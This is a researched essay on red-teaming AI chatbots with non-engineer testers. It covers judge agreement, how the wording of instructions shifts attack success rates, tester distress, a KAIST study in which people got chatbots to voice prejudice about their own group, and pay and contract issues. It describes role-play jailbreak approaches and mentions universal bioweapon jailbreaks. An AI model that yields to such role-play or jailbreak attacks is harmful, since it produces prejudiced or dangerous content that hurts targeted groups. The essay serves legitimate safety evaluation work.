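The judges still disagreed considerably. Their agreement was 0.50 out of a possible 1 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. Anthropic's reviewers reached a similar 0.49 when judging success or failure. Some of the disagreement arose because judges interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a stereotype in a fictional story breaks the rule. They also disagreed about conversations in which the tester had pushed the model into a bad reply, with some blaming the tester.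 A company that hires novelists will have to decide early how to treat fiction, because much of the novelists' work may depend on that decision.

Taking a majority vote would hide disputes between raters. Suppose two outsiders see nothing wrong with a reply and one member of the targeted group finds it hateful. The vote would record no failure, while STAR's approach at least preserves the objection and the reason for it.

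### How instructions change the result

The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues shows how much the wording of a task can matter. The 228 exercises and methods they reviewed varied along 13 dimensions. Some concern the task's text, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it includes examples or definitions of harm. Others concern the testers' expertise, the system they attack, what they may do, how long they have, how they report and what they earn.

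The experiment combined its five source texts, taken from real exercises, with three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail to produce 45 sets of instructions. One model used each set to write and repeatedly refine 100 attacks on each of five target models, and another model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

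| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

More detailed instructions had opposite effects on different types of harm, which the averages hide. For physical harm, they lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5%, perhaps because naming a specific danger made the target models more likely to refuse. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions did best, with a success rate of 22.7%. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. A company could therefore make its model look safer by choosing a different risk to test.

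The results on detail are firmer than those on examples and definitions, because the researchers deliberately varied the detail, but whether a text contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises it came from. The main patterns were the same when a more capable model was used first as the attacker and then as the target, but those tests used instructions from the same five exercises.

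All the attackers were models, so any effect on people has to be inferred. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may trigger an attacking model's safety training. A human tester, such as a novelist, wouldn't refuse to work because the instructions defined hate speech, and the definition might help her recognise a subtle case. Examples probably help people too, but if everyone copies them, the success rate could rise while the variety of failures falls.

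### What an exercise should publish

A success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions the testers were given. Some organisations withhold these instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing them. Feffer and colleagues recommend describing the instructions along their 13 dimensions when the exact text would be risky to release.

Readers also need the number of attempts, including failures, broken down by topic and by tester. They need to know which version of the model the testers attacked, what protections it had, how many tries the testers got and what counted as success. The organisers should say who or what judged the replies, how often judges disagreed and how they settled disagreements.

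A report should list each failure type with the number of people in each group who found it independently, so that readers can estimate what remains unfound. The list needn't reveal how any attack worked. A company could label a dangerous type "weapons, 14" and others could still calculate both estimates. The company should also explain how it sorted testers' findings into types and, ideally, have a second person sort a sample to see whether the totals change.

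Red teaming reports often leave out information about testers. According to Weidinger and colleagues, very few describe even the demographics of the people who judged the results. To show whether recruiting non-engineers works, a report would have to include testers' occupations, jailbreaking experience, languages and any community knowledge they were selected for. It should also cover how the organisers found them, how many dropped out, what they earned and whether they shared methods.

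Organisers can record testers' occupations by adding one question to a form. If Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers this question in 2022 and linked the answers to their attacks, researchers might already be able to compare writers and engineers using nearly 39,000 attempts. To protect testers' privacy, organisers can publish results for groups instead of individuals and merge groups so small that readers could identify someone.

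## What does the work cost the testers, and who bears the risk?

A novelist who tests whether a chatbot will support violence has to think of something violent to ask for, write the request in the voice of someone who means it, and read the reply closely enough to judge it. If the model refuses, she has to make the character more convincing and try again. Social media moderators also read disturbing material all day, but unlike the tester, they didn't help create it.

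*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it carries risks that reading alone does not. One is moral injury, which is guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own morals. The paper also cites a theory that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they should be. For example, a tester who finds she is good at writing persuasive racist messages may wonder what kind of person she is.

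### How strong is the evidence of distress?

Pendse and colleagues base much of their argument on evidence from other occupations. They cite studies of US veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. Testers don't kill anyone, so a virtual reality experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly, and showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. Knowing that a conversation is artificial evidently doesn't prevent all stress, but a brief reaction in a laboratory doesn't show lasting harm.

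In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. One red teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the style they were written in. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

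Other results were milder. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The researchers later discussed 11 possible problems with 14 workers, only one of whom identified as an AI tester. Moral injury was among the three problems the workers were least inclined to recognise. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their tasks.

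The sources that warn of harm are less independent than they look. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both of these papers and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues. Pendse and colleagues also take much of their direct evidence about red-teamers from *AURA*. It seems safe to conclude that the work distresses some testers, but these studies can't show how many or for how long.

One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of prompts helped, because it was reassuring not to have thought of them. A list would protect a novelist in the same way, but it would also prevent her from inventing prompts, which is the reason for hiring her.

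### Safeguards from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues divide red teaming into four tasks, match each with an occupation that involves similar work, and suggest what testers could borrow from it.

| Occupation | What it shares with red teaming | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious character | A separate username for testing, and time afterwards to discuss the role with other testers |
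| Therapists | Thinking constantly about harm to others | Varied assignments, and reminders of the wider purpose |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing things in detail | Learning one's own warning signs, limiting exposure, and a small ritual before and after each session |
| Content moderators | Repeating the work every day | Paid support from experienced colleagues, confidential counselling, and news of what the work achieved |

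These suggestions are sensible and mostly inexpensive, but the paper reports no trial of them with red-teamers. Evidence from moderators suggests that offering counselling may not be enough. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress, while those who used mental health services were not significantly better off. The services may still have helped, since the most distressed people are probably the most likely to use them. But moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared upsetting the counsellor or thought their employer would find out.

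Gillespie and colleagues make a related criticism of events such as the one at DEF CON. Testers may need the on-call therapists but not use them, so an organiser who concludes that an event was safe because nobody did may be wrong.

Some of the moderators' methods, such as shrinking a picture or muting a video, won't help writers, because a novelist can't obscure a sentence while she is composing it.

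### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

The strain may be greater when the insults are about the tester. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this at KAIST, a South Korean university, in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on these universities, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring and even dating.

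The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described how the stereotype had affected them and completed a questionnaire about trauma. The researchers excluded seven who showed signs of being at risk. The 20 participants were aged 19 to 38. Their fields included social welfare, animation and business, and only one named computer science.

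Each participant had a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red teaming, then spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce prejudiced remarks about people like them. They chose which chatbot to attack, usually ChatGPT, and could use templates that suggested general approaches. Afterwards the researchers offered a guided meditation and interviewed them. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

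The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 (63%) successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. Many based their scenarios on discrimination they had experienced or heard about. One, a private tutor, had learned that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and he built an attack around how such parents might talk.

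Across 81 replies, participants identified 139 instances of harmful behaviour and 41 of safe behaviour. The most common harmful behaviour, with 35 instances, was assuming that regional universities or their students were inferior. In 17 instances, the chatbot added a prejudice that the participant had not mentioned. These 17 are the most informative because participants often asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced person. A chatbot that does so on request won't necessarily insult an ordinary user.

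The participants also answered psychological questionnaires before and after the task. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the task had no effect.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
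| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | Below 0.1 | 0.708 |

The rise in distress is convincing, but the fall in participants' regard for their group is not. With six measures, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6), and the p-value for this fall was 0.049. Kim and colleagues emphasize that individual self-esteem held up, but a study of 20 people would usually miss an effect of 0.27, so a small fall is quite possible.

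Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The researchers recommended follow-up support for them. One participant asked to stop ten minutes early, but 14 thought the session was too short. Nobody reported lasting distress, although the researchers offered contact details for free counselling for only a week.

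Succeeding at an attack could be painful. One participant felt sad about her situation but proud of completing the attack, and another was angry at how well she had done. Refusals were often a relief, because some participants took them as a sign that kinder views existed in the model's training data. But a participant whose attacks kept failing felt ashamed of having to present himself as inferior each time he tried again.

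Some participants began to believe the insults. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". That is a misunderstanding, since a chatbot playing a bigot doesn't show what most people think. A company could explain this before testing begins, and Kim and colleagues recommend such teaching. They also suggest counting a good reply as an achievement, so that testers don't succeed only when a model insults them. That could improve the data too, because participants complained that the safe replies were repetitive.

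Participants also described benefits. They felt capable, became more sceptical of AI, and welcomed a chance to discuss a subject that people in South Korea tend to avoid. Most said they would take part again.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from reading insults about oneself, from reading insults in general, or from the effort of the work, which participants rated at 8.4 out of 10. The researchers excluded the people most at risk, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. A company that took fewer precautions might see more distress among its testers.

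### Does this turn experience into cheap data?

Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. The company gets a better product, while the testers relive something painful for a small fee and have no say in what happens next.

The KAIST study partly supports this objection. Its participants earned about $15 to $19 an hour, roughly half of July AI's lowest rate for writers, and contributed painful memories as well as their time. Several hoped to make AI fairer, but KAIST doesn't develop ChatGPT or Gemini, so the researchers couldn't fix the problems participants found. The participants' enthusiasm doesn't answer the objection, because people can be glad to do underpaid work. Kim and colleagues themselves ask who benefits from including such people in testing.

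The main reply is that if a company leaves these people out, someone else will decide what counts as harm to them. For example, some chatbot answers treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it through their own effort. Participants consistently judged these answers harmful because the answers presented an injustice as the graduate's problem to solve. An engineer from a prestigious university might well have marked the same advice as helpful.

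In Google DeepMind's STAR study, members of a targeted group objected to more replies than outsiders did, but were no better at getting the system to produce such replies. This is a strong reason to let people from the affected group judge replies and help write the rules, but a weaker reason to have them carry out the attacks. A company could have software or other testers do most of the attacking and pay group members to judge a sample of the results. Group members would still have to read some insults, but they wouldn't have to keep thinking of ways to make the system insult them.

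But outsiders might never think of the tutor's scenario. Kim and colleagues' participants believed outsiders couldn't ask such searching questions, but the study included no outsiders for comparison. A reasonable compromise would be to ask group members which situations to test and let them choose whether to run the attacks themselves.

An in-house red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described the same difficulty. The interviewee did not want a team made up entirely of white men, but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly see offensive material about their own group.

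### Who defines a failure, and who gets paid

According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies readily admit that their models will sometimes produce harmful content, but they rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. Social media companies started in much the same way. They realized they needed moderators when users posted things they hadn't expected, and early moderators followed the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down". The companies worked out their rules in private, and this secrecy later became a political liability.

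Gillespie and colleagues also describe how testers' pay varies. Employees have a salary and job security but may not be able to refuse an assignment. Outside experts may receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money, and volunteers may receive nothing. Companies increasingly pass the work to outsourcing firms, often overseas, which makes it harder to identify the workers and enforce their rights. Many content moderators worked under similar arrangements, and some developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Most large platforms were slow to respond, though they now offer mental health support and limit what moderators see.

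The essay contains no new data. Its comparison with moderation seems to fit someone at an outsourcing firm who reads violent output all day better than a novelist on a well-paid contract for a few weeks. The essay's point about definitions applies to both, because neither usually decides what the company will treat as a failure.

The work can also fall to people who may find it hard to refuse. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* recalled a senior male colleague, who has since resigned, saying that looking at AI-generated pornography affected his sex life. A manager also thought the work could affect men's physical health. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, but there is broader evidence in the interviews that support was poor. Most of the companies provided no formal psychological help, and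 testers relied on each other.

By contrast, everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support. The researchers found some respondents through technology companies and their suppliers, and companies that look after their workers may have been more willing to help.

### Contracts, confidentiality and bans

Short contracts suit a company that needs a constant supply of new testers, but distress may appear after the contract ends. Contractors may also lack the health insurance that employees get. One contractor told Zhang and colleagues that the well-being sessions at work were "not for vendors".

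In January 2025, contractors who helped to train AI models filed a class action against Scale AI and two other firms, alleging that the firms had not accurately disclosed how disturbing the material would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). The claimed harms include depression, anxiety and moral injury, according to a law firm's summary of the case (Epstein Becker Green, *Tasked with Troubling Content*). Scale replied that it complies with the law, lets workers opt out and offers wellness programmes (Best of AI, *Scale AI is facing a third worker lawsuit in about a month*). These are allegations about AI training work in general, but a company hiring writers could face the same complaint if its advert promised creative work and didn't mention what they would have to read.

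Low pay is another common complaint. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier (one of the firms in that lawsuit) and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating replies. AlgorithmWatch accuses the industry of cutting wages to the bare minimum.

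Confidentiality agreements help keep dangerous jailbreaks from spreading, but they can also discourage testers from describing their working conditions or seeking support. Pendse and colleagues point out that an agreement covering attacks may not cover a tester's feelings about them, and suggest that testers from different companies could meet to talk. They would also like a union like the one for American actors, which could negotiate rest time and health insurance. Nervous contractors may not want to rely on their own reading of a contract, so companies could help by stating plainly that testers may discuss their health, pay and hours.

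Testers who use their own accounts take a different risk, because a company can ban them for producing the content they were looking for, as OpenAI did to one university laboratory. Unlike hired testers, who normally have the company's permission, hobbyists have it only if there is a safe harbour. A hobbyist who is banned could lose a tool they also use for their job.

Testers often don't learn what became of their reports. Not hearing about the good their work did was one of the problems that workers in the *AURA* workshops recognised most strongly. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed. Moderators felt most motivated when they knew they had helped someone, so Pendse and colleagues recommend telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. This would take little effort. If a company can't name any such features,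 its testing may not be making its systems safer, which is a more serious problem than low morale.

### Testers keep the skill

Someone who learns to break models can still do it after the contract ends. The KAIST study suggests that people can learn the basics in an afternoon. Kim and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes of instruction and some templates, and the participants judged most of their own attempts successful. One participant remarked that the technology was easy to misuse. But the participants were trying to get prejudiced remarks from ordinary chatbots, which is much easier than getting useful instructions for a weapon from a well-defended model.

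The researchers did not follow the participants afterwards, so the study can't show whether anyone misused what they learned. Some participants said they would now prompt AI more ethically and wanted to warn others, especially children, about its risks. That is mildly reassuring, although people are unlikely to tell researchers that they plan to do harm.

Training most testers probably adds little risk. Hobbyists were already learning from each other's jailbreaks online in 2022, so a company that trains a novelist teaches her little that she couldn't find herself. Particular attacks also go out of date, as those from the 2025 contest had by the time of GPT-5.6. A tester who keeps practising could find new ones, but so could anyone else with enough patience.

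The risk is greater when a tester learns something that isn't public, such as a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. Anthropic assessed applicants' ethics before its 2024 trial, but it relied on written answers, which a dishonest applicant could have faked. Limiting what each tester knows seems more dependable. A company can withdraw special access when a contract ends and avoid showing testers each other's most dangerous discoveries. It can still tell a novelist that her report led to a fix, since she already knows how her attack worked.
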